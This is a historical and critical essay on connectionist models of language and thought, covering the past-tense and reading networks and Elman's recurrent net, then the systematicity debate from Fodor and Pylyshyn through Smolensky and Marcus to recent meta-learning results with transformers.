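Their network received the sound of a verb and had to produce the sound of its past tense. Its units were either on or off and had no order, so the researchers captured the order of sounds by coding each word as a set of overlapping triples. With # for the edge of a word, *came* consists of #kA, kAm and Am#. If English has 35 distinct sounds, there are over 42,000 such triples, and connecting every input triple to every output triple would take about two billion weights, far too many for their computers. They therefore replaced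 the individual sounds with phonetic features, such as "vowel" or "made at the front of the mouth", and kept 460 triples of features. Each triple of sounds switched on 16 of these. The researchers also switched on many similar ones, so that what the network learned about one verb would spread to others that sounded like it.

The network had 460 input units and 460 output units, with every input connected to every output, for a total of 211,600 weights. It learned with the rule Rosenblatt had used for the perceptron. Fixed procedures translated words into features and back.

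Rumelhart and McClelland sorted 506 verbs by frequency. They first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, showing it each one ten times. They then added 410 more, 334 of them regular, and ran through all 420 another 190 times. The network immediately got worse at the common irregular verbs. For about the next twenty passes, its output matched regularised forms such as *gived* and *gaved*, taken together, better than correct forms such as *gave*. After that, the correct forms gradually became the better match, and by the end of training the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

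A much smaller network in the same chapter helps explain the dip. It has eight input and eight output units, and every input pattern switches on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to copy the first two and swap 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The one exception is 1-4-7, which stays the same. The researchers first trained the network on 1-4-7 and 2-5-8 alone. These patterns share no active units, so they don't interfere, and after twenty presentations each output unit was right nearly 90 per cent of the time. They then trained it on all eighteen patterns. Nine of these have input unit 7 on, and in eight of the nine the correct output is unit 8. Within ten passes, the network was applying the rule to 1-4-7 as well. Once the regular patterns were nearly perfect, they caused few further changes to the weights, but the exception still produced errors, which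 slowly strengthened the weights from units 1 and 4 until they overrode the general pattern.

The other 86 verbs were rarer, and the large network had not been trained on them. On the 14 irregular verbs, it often made errors a child might make, such as *catched* and *digged*, but it also produced *wept* for *weep* and *clung* for *cling*. For the 72 regular verbs, the researchers let the decoder choose among strings of sounds and counted every form that scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

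| Forms above the threshold | Regular verbs |
|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 |
| The correct form and a wrong one | 12 |
| Only a wrong form | 6 |
| None | 6 |

English has three regular past-tense endings, the final sounds of *walked*, *jogged* and *patted*, and the network never ranked a wrong one above the right one. Like preschool children, it tended to leave verbs that already end in *t* or *d* unchanged, and it regularised verbs like *blow* more often than verbs like *catch*, though nobody had designed it to do either. The linguists who collected the data on *blow* had suggested that children fail to notice that *blow* and *blew* are forms of the same verb. The network always received the two forms as a pair and still did worst on such verbs, so its difficulty must have had another cause, probably how unusual their vowel changes are.

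These runs were slow on the computers of the time. The training took 260 hours. Testing the 86 new verbs with a free choice of sounds took another 28 hours, and the researchers estimated that using that test throughout training would have taken over three years.

Rumelhart and McClelland called the model "a distinct alternative" to the view that children learn explicit rules. They argued that a child does not need to discover that a rule exists, what it is, or which verbs are exceptions.

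### Pinker and Prince

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied in 1988 with *On Language and Connectionism*, a paper of more than a hundred pages. They called the model a tour de force and wished that other theories of language learning were as explicit, but they argued that the model was wrong about almost everything it was meant to explain.

Pinker and Prince started with the network's answers to the new regular verbs. It gave *membled* as the past tense of *mail*, *toureder* for *tour* and something like *squawked* for *squat*. It added the past-tense ending twice to several verbs, as in *typeded*, and gave no answer for *jump* or *pump*. They counted 24 failures among the 72 verbs, where a failure meant that a wrong form passed the threshold or nothing did (see the table above). Rumelhart and McClelland emphasised that the correct form had passed the threshold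 for 60 verbs, or 83 per cent, and that Berko's young children had produced regular endings for only 51 per cent of her invented verbs. Pinker and Prince answered that such experiments underestimate children, and that children in any case outgrow such errors. An adult doesn't hesitate between *kid* and *kidded* as the past tense of *kid*, but the network was still making these errors at the end of its training.

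They traced many of the errors to the coding of sounds. *Slit* and *silt* share no triples, so the code represents them as unrelated, although English speakers hear them as similar and languages often change one such form into the other. In the Australian language Oykangand, *albal* means "straight" and *albalbal* means "ramrod straight", but both words consist of the same five triples, so the network cannot tell them apart. The code also made unnatural rules easy to learn. The network could learn to reverse every word, turning *brag* into *garb*, as easily as it could learn to leave every word unchanged, yet no language reverses its words this way. Because the input contained only sound, the network could not give *ring* and *wring* their different past tenses, *rang* and *wrung*.

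Critics also pointed out that a speaker who knows the regular rule can add the ending to any verb stem, whatever it sounds like. The network only had associations between particular features, so it might produce no answer for a new verb with an unfamiliar combination of sounds. Marcus (2003) later compared such rules to algebra, because a rule like "progressive = stem + *ing*" holds for any stem put in place of the variable.

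The most damaging objection concerned the dip. In the first ten passes, only 20 per cent of the network's verbs were regular. From the eleventh, 80 per cent were, and performance fell at exactly that point. Rumelhart and McClelland had admitted that their schedule exaggerated the change, but defended it on the grounds that children first master a few common verbs, which are mostly irregular, and then acquire many new ones quickly. Pinker and Prince checked this against transcripts of four children and found that about half of each child's verbs were regular at every stage, with no rise before the children began to say things like *goed*. Most English plurals are regular, even among common nouns, so a sudden influx of regular words also cannot explain why a child who has used an irregular plural correctly would later regularize it. One boy, Adam, said *feet* nine times in his recorded speech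 before he first said *foots*, more than a year later.

They also sketched a rule-based program that generates many candidate rules, strengthens each one whenever a verb fits it, and lets the candidates compete. Such a program could produce errors like *speaked* for much the same reason as the network. Although unfinished, the sketch shows that matching children's errors is not necessarily evidence for networks, because any system that strengthens common patterns and lets them compete may fit the errors about as well.

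### The replies

In a letter answering questions about their paper, Pinker and Prince wrote that they had never claimed that such networks could not learn the past tense in principle. They wanted to know whether people learn it that way. In a letter of September 1988, Prince and Pinker (1988) wrote that connectionists could either take a specific network seriously and test its predictions or retreat to networks in general. They argued that networks in general can compute almost anything and so explain nothing without the rules they implement.

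The psychologists Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman accepted that the abrupt change in training should be removed. In a 1991 paper they trained a network with hidden units on a fixed vocabulary of about 500 artificial verbs. Some verbs took a regular ending, some changed a vowel, some stayed the same and a few had arbitrary past tenses. The researchers varied the size of each group and how often each verb appeared. The network still got individual irregular verbs right, then wrong, then right again, because different groups competed for the same weights. In 1993 they let the vocabulary grow gradually from 20 verbs. The network began to apply the regular ending to new verbs after it had learned about 50 verbs, which they called a critical mass.

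These results are good evidence against the claim that a network needs a sudden shift in its input to produce a dip. They are weaker evidence about how English-speaking children learn, because the language was artificial and the researchers chose the mixture of words. Gary Marcus argued in 1995 that the timing of the errors in the later study still depended on how the researchers had scheduled the new vocabulary. He and his colleagues had also found, in recordings of children's speech, that overregularisation was rarer than textbooks suggested. The typical child made such errors in only about 2.5 per cent of the cases where they were possible. The original network went through a period when regularised forms were stronger than correct ones, a much deeper dip than most children show.

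Other researchers replaced the triples with codes that gave each sound a position in the syllable, and some added information about meaning so that *ring* and *wring* could have different past tenses. These changes removed several of the faults that Pinker and Prince had listed, so those faults were not inherent to networks. But each change also built in knowledge about language that the network had not learned.

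### Reading words aloud

English spelling has the same mixture of patterns and exceptions as English verbs. Rogers and McClelland (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, call such domains quasiregular and point out that even the exceptions mostly follow the patterns. In *pint*, for example, only the vowel is unusual. In the leading theory of reading in the 1980s, people nevertheless had two separate routes from print to speech. One applied rules for turning letters into sounds, and the other looked up whole words, including the exceptions.

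In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland published a network that used one set of weights to pronounce both regular and irregular words. It had 400 units for spelling, 200 hidden units and 460 units for sound. They trained it by backpropagation on about 2,900 one-syllable words, presenting common words more often than rare ones. After 250 passes it mispronounced fewer than 3 per cent of the training words.

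The network also reproduced a well-known pattern in reading speed. Adults are slow to read rare exceptions such as *pint* aloud, but they read a common exception such as *have* almost as fast as a regular word. In the network, training on a common word had adjusted the weights so often that its irregularity no longer mattered much. A rare exception got less training, and the many regular words with similar spellings pushed the weights toward the regular pronunciation. The network took the same time over every word, so Seidenberg and McClelland also had to choose a substitute for reading time, and they reasonably used the size of the network's error.

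Derek Besner and three colleagues tested the network in 1990 on nonwords, which are pronounceable strings such as *nust* that a reader has never seen. Skilled adults read roughly nine in ten acceptably, but the network read little more than half on some lists. The result was serious because reading nonwords was the main evidence for a separate set of rules.

Seidenberg and McClelland replied that the network had been trained on fewer than 3,000 words, while adults know tens of thousands, so nobody should expect it to generalise as well. Max Coltheart and his colleagues tested this explanation in 1993 with a program that extracted letter-to-sound rules from the same words. The program then read nearly all the nonwords correctly, which showed that the training words contained enough information and that the network had not used it.

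In 1996 David Plaut, McClelland, Seidenberg and Karalyn Patterson found the main reason the old network read nonwords poorly. It still coded words as triples, so the *m* in *mat* and the *m* in *smile* activated different units, and what it learned about one helped it little with the other. The new network had 105 units for spelling, one for each letter or letter group in each part of the syllable, along with 100 hidden units and 61 for sound. They trained it on about 3,000 words, hardly more than before. It learned the words and read nonwords about as well as adults do.

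This is among the clearest evidence from the period about what limited a model's performance. The network was smaller, and the amount of data and the learning method changed little, but a better code removed most of the gap. The result refuted the argument that one network could not read both exceptions and nonwords. However, the success depended on the researchers, who had built into the code the fact that letters play similar roles in similar parts of a syllable.

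Plaut and his colleagues also tried to explain surface dyslexia, a disorder in which brain-damaged patients read *pint* to rhyme with *mint* but read nonwords well. Removing parts of the network did not reproduce the most severe cases. They proposed that healthy readers rely partly on word meanings to read exceptions like *pint*, so losing those meanings exposes a weakness in the direct path from spelling to sound. Many patients with semantic dementia, who gradually lose their knowledge of meanings, do misread exceptions. A few have lost much of that knowledge and still read exceptions well, which the two-route theory explains more easily.

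### Elman's network

The past-tense and reading networks received a whole word at once. Speech arrives in sequence, and a sentence can be of any length. The linguist Jeffrey Elman, of the University of California, San Diego, published a simple way to deal with this in 1990, in *Finding Structure in Time*. After each word the network copies the activations of its hidden units into a set of context units. When the next word arrives, the hidden units receive the word together with this copy of their own previous state:

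*h*ₜ = σ(*Wx*ₜ + *Uh*ₜ₋₁ + *b*)

Here *x*ₜ is the current word, *h*ₜ is the pattern on the hidden units, *W* and *U* are weights, and *b* is the set of biases. Each hidden pattern depends on the previous one, so some trace of earlier words can survive for several steps.

Elman trained the network to predict the next word of a sentence, so the sentence itself supplied the correct answer. This avoided an awkward requirement of the past-tense model, which needed something to pair each verb with its correct past tense and present both together. Many words can follow *the boy*, so a network cannot always predict the next word correctly. The best it can do is learn which words are likely.

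In the most influential experiment, a program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29. Every word had its own input unit, so the input did not show that *boy* was more like *girl* than like *smash*. After the network had made six passes through the 27,534 words, Elman averaged its hidden patterns for each word and grouped the similar ones. The network had separated nouns from verbs, living things from objects among the nouns, and people from animals among the living things. Elman then replaced *man* with a new word, *zog*. Without more training, the hidden pattern for *zog* took a similar place among the other words to the one *man* had held.

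Elman's program generated the sentences from templates such as a human noun, a verb of eating and a food, so these categories were built into the sentences from the start. The result shows that a learner can recover grammatical categories from word order alone if word order carries enough information about them. The simulation used only 29 words, so it cannot show whether the speech children hear carries enough.

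Elman soon moved to sentences with relative clauses, in which a verb may have to agree with a noun several words earlier. In 1993 he reported that the network learned these only if he gave it simple sentences first, or limited its memory at first and then extended it. He suggested that children's limited memory might also help them learn language. Douglas Rohde and Plaut repeated the work in 1999 and found that starting with simple sentences gave no advantage and was sometimes harmful. The results probably differed because of training details such as the starting weights, so a psychological conclusion could depend on settings with no obvious counterpart in children. More generally, longer gaps between related words made networks harder to train.

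Thomas and McClelland choose Elman's network as one of three early models that best illustrate connectionism, alongside the past-tense model and an earlier model of how people recognise letters.

### Catastrophic interference

The dip in the past-tense model's performance was a form of forgetting, because new verbs changed the weights that the old ones depended on. The network recovered because it kept training on the first ten verbs. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen asked what would happen if training on the old material stopped.

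They first trained a backpropagation network on the seventeen single-digit sums that include a one, from 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9, until it had learned them all. Then, much as a school might, they trained it only on the seventeen sums that include a two. After a single pass through the twos, the network had forgotten many of the ones sums, and with more training it forgot nearly all of them. At first it even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

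McCloskey and Cohen compared this with a 1959 experiment on people. The participants learned to give one word in response to another and then learned new responses to the same words. After thorough practice on the new responses, they could still recall about half of the old ones. The network lost all of the old responses before it had properly learned the new ones. McCloskey and Cohen called this effect catastrophic interference.

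Backpropagation reduces the error only on the examples it is given. If the old examples are absent, training on new ones can change any weights the two sets share. The overlap that lets a network generalise, as from chimpanzees to gorillas, therefore also lets new learning disrupt what the network learned before. Several researchers reduced this interference by making hidden patterns overlap less, but their networks then tended to lose some of the generalisation that made distributed representation attractive.

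McClelland, the neuroscientist Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly responded in 1995 with a theory of why the brain might have two memory systems. People with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, can't form lasting memories of new events, but they often keep memories from years before. McClelland and his colleagues proposed that the hippocampus stores each experience quickly, in patterns that overlap very little. It then reactivates these memories repeatedly, during sleep for example, so that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can learn them slowly and mixed in with everything else. In this theory, the neocortex behaves like a backpropagation network, and the hippocampus supplies the old examples that McCloskey and Cohen had removed.

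One simulation showed the benefit of mixing new facts with old ones. A network that had already learned facts about plants and animals was trained on the penguin, a bird that swims but cannot fly. When it was trained on the penguin alone, it learned quickly, but its knowledge of other animals suffered. When the penguin was mixed with the old facts, learning took much longer but did little damage to that knowledge.

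The theory also linked the model's fault to evidence from outside network research. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and McNaughton had reported that hippocampal cells which fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. Later evidence did not fit the theory's assumption that the neocortex always learns slowly. In 2007 a group in Edinburgh found that rats which already knew which flavours went with which places could learn new pairs in one trial, and that within two days these memories could survive damage to the hippocampus. McClelland responded in 2013 with simulations in which a network learned new facts quickly, and with little interference, when they were consistent with what it had already learned.

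### What a simulation can establish

A working simulation shows that a mechanism is sufficient to produce some behaviour, which can be valuable when many people believe the behaviour requires something else. Before 1986, errors such as *goed* seemed to prove that children had learned a rule. The past-tense model, despite its other flaws, made that inference unsafe. Rumelhart and McClelland used the word "sufficient" when they stated their main claim.

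Showing that a mechanism can produce a behavior doesn't show that people use it. The rule-based sketch by Pinker and Prince could produce similar errors, and Coltheart's program read nonwords better than the competing network. McClelland (1988) defended connectionist models partly on the grounds that they had helped to clarify which evidence could separate one theory from another and were beginning to lead to new experiments. The past-tense and reading debates support him on this. Many of the facts that now count against the original models, such as the low rate of children's errors, became important because there was a model they could contradict.

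Researchers trained the networks to pronounce words or inflect verbs correctly, not to reproduce human errors or reading times. This weakens the objection, often made by critics and also discussed by Thomas and McClelland, that a network with thousands of adjustable weights could fit anything. A more serious problem was that the researchers chose how to code the input, which examples to present and in what order, when to stop training, and which number to compare with human behaviour. Rumelhart and McClelland acknowledged that it was not entirely clear which stretch of training corresponded to preschool children, or which measure corresponded to the percentage of regularised verbs, so they reported several stretches and chose a ratio that seemed closest. The model's ranking of irregular verbs matched the children's best in the earliest stretch.

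The largest changes in these models' performance came from such choices about training and coding. The abrupt training schedule produced much of the past-tense dip, and changing the code for letters improved the reading of nonwords from poor to normal. A psychologist who saw only the successful version could easily credit the learning rule with an improvement that came from the coding. In 1991 McCloskey argued that a network that imitates people may be almost as hard to understand as people are, and that it is closer to an object of study than to a theory until someone can explain which of its features produce the behaviour. Researchers partly met this demand for the reading models, because the failure on nonwords forced them to find out why the network generalised badly.

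### Connectionist modelling after 1995

The dispute over verbs continued and spread to other cases, including German plurals. Marcus, Pinker and colleagues argued in 1995 that Germans treat the rare plural ending *-s* as the default for unfamiliar or unusual nouns. This looked like a rule that did not depend on frequency, which a network that relies on common patterns should find difficult. Rogers and McClelland think such attempts to draw a sharp line between rules and similarity have failed. They cite later studies of German and English, and they point to verbs such as *say* and *keep*, whose past tenses change the vowel but still add the regular *d* or *t*. Their interpretation is partisan, but regular and irregular verbs do overlap, and a theory that sends each verb to one of two separate systems has to account for that.

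Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) conclude that it is unclear who "won" the past-tense debate. They think the core ideas of the past-tense model have been assimilated into the study of language, where researchers now pay much more attention to statistical structure. Both men built connectionist models of reading, so they had an interest in this verdict, but work from outside their circle supports it. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-old babies two minutes of continuous artificial speech. Afterwards the babies could distinguish its "words" from other sequences, using only how reliably one syllable followed another. Elman had shown in 1990 that a network predicting the next letter makes larger errors at the beginnings of words, which gives a similar clue to where words start. The experiment with babies made learning from statistics a mainstream subject in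 child development, though it does not show that babies use such a network.

Researchers with rival theories of reading borrowed from each other. Coltheart's later two-route model kept its explicit rules but let information flow in parallel between letters and words, as in McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 letter-recognition model. In 2007 Conrad Perry, Johannes Ziegler and Marco Zorzi combined a store of whole words with a two-layer network that learned the relations between spelling and sound. Researchers could still disagree about the number of routes, but they no longer had to choose between a network and a program of rules.

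Connectionism lost its place as the new general theory of the mind. During the 2000s many cognitive scientists turned to Bayesian models, which treat thinking as reasoning about probabilities. In these models, the researcher often specifies in advance what kinds of structure a learner may consider. Supporters of the two approaches set out their differences in a pair of articles in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2010. Connectionists were still publishing models of semantic dementia, everyday action and word learning at that time, but mostly as specialists in those subjects.

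## Arguments that networks could not explain thought

The disputes over verbs and reading concerned particular models, and a better model could resolve them. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that no connectionist model could explain thought, however well it performed, unless it was a symbolic system underneath. Both had long held that people think in a code of symbols rather like a language. An argument like theirs can count against a whole class of models at once, unlike a single failed simulation. But it depends on all its premises being true, and experiments can test several of them.

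### The argument from systematicity

Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and contrasted it with knowing a phrase book. A tourist can memorise the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and still have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never know their own language in this piecemeal way. If understanding a sentence means being able to think the thought it expresses, then thought must be systematic too. The argument runs as follows:

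1. Thought is systematic. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. A theory of the mind must explain why this is so. It is not enough for the theory to allow systematic minds. It must show why nature produces no other kind.
3. A connectionist network can be systematic, but nothing in connectionism requires it to be.
4. Connectionism therefore either fails to explain thought or succeeds by implementing a symbolic system, and then the symbols do the explaining.

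In a symbolic system, the thoughts that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John have the same parts in different positions, so a mind that can form one can form the other. In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, each thought has its own node, and a network may contain either node without the other. Inference has the same problem, because a network could infer *P* from "*P* and *Q* and *R*" but not from "*P* and *Q*", or could draw such conclusions only from premises acquired on a particular day. Hinton had suggested using units for combinations such as John-as-lover. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this unit would be no more closely connected to the unit for John-as-loved than to any other.

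Fodor and Pylyshyn also had an older argument, from productivity. People seem able, in principle, to understand an unlimited number of sentences, which suggests that they apply a finite set of rules repeatedly. Rumelhart and McClelland doubted this, because people can barely follow a sentence like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that people easily follow "This Is the House That Jack Built", a nursery rhyme that also puts clauses inside clauses. But they did not want to depend on the idealisation of unlimited capacity, which connectionists rejected, and the argument from systematicity does not require it.

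Fodor and Pylyshyn still thought connectionists could use networks to study how the brain carries out symbolic operations. A symbolic mind might run on neurons much as a computer program runs on electronic circuits. They thought that many of the attractions of networks, such as speed and resistance to damage, belonged at this lower level.

### How systematic are people?

The first premise is hard to deny for short, simple sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended it to animals. They argued that an animal that can learn to choose the picture with a square larger than a triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one with a triangle larger than a square. They called this an empirical question and offered their answer as a bet.

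Their claim that logically similar inferences are equally available to people is much weaker. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida two versions of a puzzle invented by the psychologist Peter Wason. In each, the students saw four cards and an if-then rule, and had to choose which cards to turn over to check whether anything broke the rule. Hardly anyone solved the version with letters and numbers. About three-quarters solved a version with the same logical form, in which anyone drinking beer had to be over 19. Defenders of symbols can reply that people treat permission as a separate kind of problem, or that they have the logical ability but fail to use it. Those replies may be right, but they make the claim harder to test, because almost any gap in performance could then count as a failure to use an ability.

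Rogers and McClelland make a similar point about language. In "The birdwatcher saw the bird with binoculars", people assume the birdwatcher used the binoculars to see the bird. In "The bird saw the birdwatcher with binoculars", they assume the birdwatcher had the binoculars. Both sentences have the same parts of speech in the same order, so readers must be using what they know about birds and binoculars to work out the grammar. A system that applied its rules without regard to content would need some extra way to do this.

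Human systematicity is therefore partial. This removes some, but not all, of the argument's force, because people can also work out sentences whose content doesn't help them. Rogers and McClelland accept this and cite Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is nonsense but clearly grammatical. A good theory has to explain both this ability and why content affects people so much. The philosopher Kent Johnson argued in 2004 that careful definitions of systematicity are either trivial or false. The *Connectionism* article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his view as one reason to replace the general dispute with more specific tests.

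### Do symbols explain it any better?

In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin made the second premise stricter by requiring that systematicity follow from a theory as a matter of natural law. If training happened to make a network systematic, they argued, that would be an accident and would not explain systematicity.

Several philosophers, including Kenneth Aizawa and Robert Matthews, objected that symbolic theories fail this test as well. Fodor and Pylyshyn derived systematicity from the assumptions that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases and that a sentence can consist of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase. Their explanation depends mostly on those assumptions, which the use of symbols does not guarantee. A programmer can easily write a symbolic grammar that puts lovers and the loved in separate categories, so that it accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John".

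Both sides therefore still have to explain why human minds have the rules or weights they have, and learning is an obvious candidate. In ordinary speech most names occur both before and after verbs, so a learner that picks up this pattern might come to treat names alike in both positions. Fodor and McLaughlin would call that an accident of training, but scientists often explain regularities by their history. Biologists, for example, use descent and development to explain why nearly all mammals have seven neck vertebrae, although other numbers are possible. Training would be a reasonable explanation of systematic minds if it reliably produced systematic networks, but in 1988 nobody had shown that it did.

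Whether the third premise holds depends on the kind of network. David Chalmers pointed out in 1993 that the argument, taken at face value, would apply to every neural network, including one that implements a symbolic system. The brain is a neural network, so the argument would also imply that human thought could not be systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn had exempted networks that implement symbols, so their target was networks whose representations have no internal structure. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had never committed themselves to such representations and had tried many times to build structured ones.

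### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky, then at the University of Colorado, made the best-known attempt to show that networks could explain thought without merely implementing symbols. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) proposed a level of description between symbols and neurons, where the numbers in a network represent features finer than the concepts people consciously use. Symbolic rules then describe the network's behaviour only approximately, much as Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

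A concept can therefore differ from one context to another. Subtracting the pattern for a can without coffee from the pattern for a can with coffee leaves a pattern for something like ground coffee. The same subtraction with a tree leaves a pattern for something like beans. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this would ruin logical inference. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows only if "slower than" means the same thing each time, and they said that nobody had defined a kind of similarity that could replace identical meaning.

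In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), John McCarthy, one of the founders of symbolic AI, found such a level plausible enough to explore. He was even more interested in Smolensky's conjecture that the symbolic level cannot stand on its own, especially where intuition is important.

Smolensky later proposed a mathematical method, the tensor product, for storing structure in a pattern of activation. It represents each word and each role as a list of numbers, then multiplies every number for the word by every number for the role. Suppose John is (1, 3) and Mary is (2, 1), while the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of the loved is (1, −1). Binding John to the role of lover gives four products, 1 × 1, 1 × 1, 3 × 1 and 3 × 1, each stored in its own unit. Binding Mary to the role of the loved gives four more, which are added to the values in the same units.

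| Unit | John as lover | Mary as loved | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

To find the lover in "John loves Mary", the network adds units 1 and 2, adds units 3 and 4, and halves each total. The result, (1, 3), represents John. To find the person loved, it subtracts within each pair and halves the results, which gives (2, 1), representing Mary. Every unit carries information about both people, so no unit stands for John alone. Yet the scheme is systematic, because any name that can fill one role can also fill the other.

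Fodor and McLaughlin objected that the network does not contain the symbols. A program can act on the word "John" in a written sentence, but in the network only the four activations have any effect. Smolensky accepted this description and saw it as an advantage, because the symbolic account could then be approximately true without describing the mechanism.

The tensor product shows that a network does not need a separate, unrelated node for every thought, but it is less successful at explaining human thought. It needs many units, because binding a word represented by 100 numbers to a role represented by 10 already takes 1,000, and each level of nesting multiplies the total again. More seriously, Smolensky supplied the roles and the binding operation himself. The network was systematic because he had designed it to be, which left open whether a network could become systematic by learning.

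### Marcus and the missing digit

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) argued that the usual networks, which aim to do without symbols, could not explain thought. He accepted that these networks could represent the functions in question, so his argument concerns what they can learn. He defined a network's training space by the features that appear in its training examples. A test item lies outside this space if it includes a value that some input unit never had in training.

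Marcus's main example is the identity function, which copies its input. He trained networks with ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units on binary numbers. When he trained one on all 1,024 possible numbers, it learned to copy them. He then trained a network only on even numbers, which all end in 0 in binary. Given ten ones, it output nine ones and a zero. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of layers or the order of the examples did not help.

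The failure follows from the equations of backpropagation. They change a weight in proportion to the activation of the unit that sends the signal. The last input unit was always at 0, so its weights never changed. The last output unit always had a target of 0, so training pushed its output toward 0. Training the other output units to copy their inputs did not affect the weights leading into this one. In informal tests, adults consistently copied the final 1. Marcus admitted that the network's answer was a perfectly reasonable conclusion from the examples, but argued that people draw a different one.

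Marcus found the same problem in Elman's type of network. After training on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", it did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket". A network that had learned the pattern for 999 words would still fail on the thousandth. Broader experience did not necessarily help either. After Marcus taught the copying network to copy all the numbers, both odd and even, he trained it to reverse the digits of even numbers, but it did not extend the reversal to odd ones.

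Marcus's argument is more precise than Fodor and Pylyshyn's, and it is convincing for the networks he described, but he limited it to models that train each connection weight independently. A network that uses one set of weights for every digit can learn from the first nine positions that 1 becomes 1 and 0 becomes 0. It applies the same weights to the tenth position, so it copies odd numbers correctly without having seen one. Image-recognition networks already shared weights across positions in 1989. Marcus could reply that a modeller who shares weights has built in an operation that applies to any digit, which is what he means by a variable. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call such a network symbolic.

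### How trained networks have done since

In 1994 Robert Hadley turned the philosophical dispute into a set of tests. The easiest requires a network to handle new sentences made of familiar words. Strong systematicity, as he called it, requires the network to handle "Mary loves John" even if "Mary" has never been a subject in training. His hardest test requires it to get the meaning right as well. Young children seem able to do something similar. Marcus cites a 1993 experiment in which Michael Tomasello and Raquel Olguin taught nonsense nouns to children under 23 months old. The children could use a noun as an object after hearing it only as a subject.

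Networks soon passed the easiest test. Several groups claimed success on the harder ones, but Hadley disputed most of their claims. In 2012 Peter Jansen and Scott Watter reported networks that could judge the grammar of sentences whose words had never appeared in training. The researchers had coded each word by what the thing it names looks like or does. A critic could say this coding gave the networks a hint about grammar, though a child who meets a new word often has the same information.

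In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether more powerful recurrent networks could translate simple commands into actions, such as "jump twice" into two jumps. When the researchers chose the training commands at random, the best networks got more than 99 per cent of the remaining commands right. In another test, "jump" appeared in training only by itself, while other verbs appeared in many combinations. Even the best networks got only about 1 per cent of the new "jump" commands right. The networks also did poorly on commands that required longer sequences of actions than those in training.

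João Loula, Baroni and Lake published a follow-up the same year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their networks showed strong semantic systematicity because they could carry out "jump around right", a phrase missing from the training set. The result is less impressive given that the training set contained many other commands with "around right". The networks failed when they had to combine "around" and "right" for the first time.

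Lake and Baroni had much better results in 2023 with meta-learning, which means training a network to learn. They gave a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, thousands of small invented languages, each with a few examples and some new phrases to interpret. The words changed meaning from one language to the next, so the network had to work out each meaning from the examples rather than memorise it, and then combine it with others. On a similar task, people gave the systematic answer about 80 per cent of the time. The network did about as well and made some of the same mistakes. It also solved the "jump" problem with an error rate below 1 per cent, but it still failed completely when the answers had to be longer than those in training.

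This is the best direct answer so far to the demand for a mechanism. A standard network became systematic in a human-like way because it was trained to. But Lake and Baroni generated the languages from grammars, so the training was far more orderly than a child's experience. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, suggest that ordinary text may have a similar effect. The text used to train a language model constantly introduces new words and topics, and the model has to use the earlier part of a passage to predict the rest, which is also a kind of practice in learning.

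Tests from 2025 gave mixed results. Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug found that standard networks learned to combine the parts of a task in new ways when they had enough units and data and the training examples covered the possible combinations well. In the networks that succeeded, a weighted sum of hidden activations could identify the parts. Philipp Mondorf and colleagues tested models on new combinations of movements and rotations of shapes on a grid. A small transformer trained by meta-learning did well, while much larger general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, did badly. Newer models have replaced those, so their failure is weak evidence about the limits of language models in 2026.

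The claim that networks cannot learn to be systematic is therefore false, at least for tasks like these. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still reply that Redhardt and his colleagues found parts inside the network because it had learned to implement symbols. That reply preserves their conclusion but undermines their expectation that symbolic theory would guide the design of such a system, since here a general learning method produced the structure without it.

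### Demonstrations and theory

Another criticism, which Fodor and Pylyshyn made in a footnote, has held up rather well. They wrote that connectionists used a lot of mathematics, but not to find the limits of what their networks could do. In their view, connectionists built interesting mechanisms and tried them out, so they had little idea what the mechanisms were good for in general.

The psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love built an explanation around this in 2011. In their view, researchers in both the perceptron era and the 1980s were so excited by what networks could compute that they neglected to ask what the models implied about the mind. When critics attacked the networks' abilities, researchers had too little theory or evidence to fall back on, and the field suffered a major setback. They argued that the field recovered only after researchers began to treat the models as specific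 claims about mechanisms and to ask what the models could not predict.

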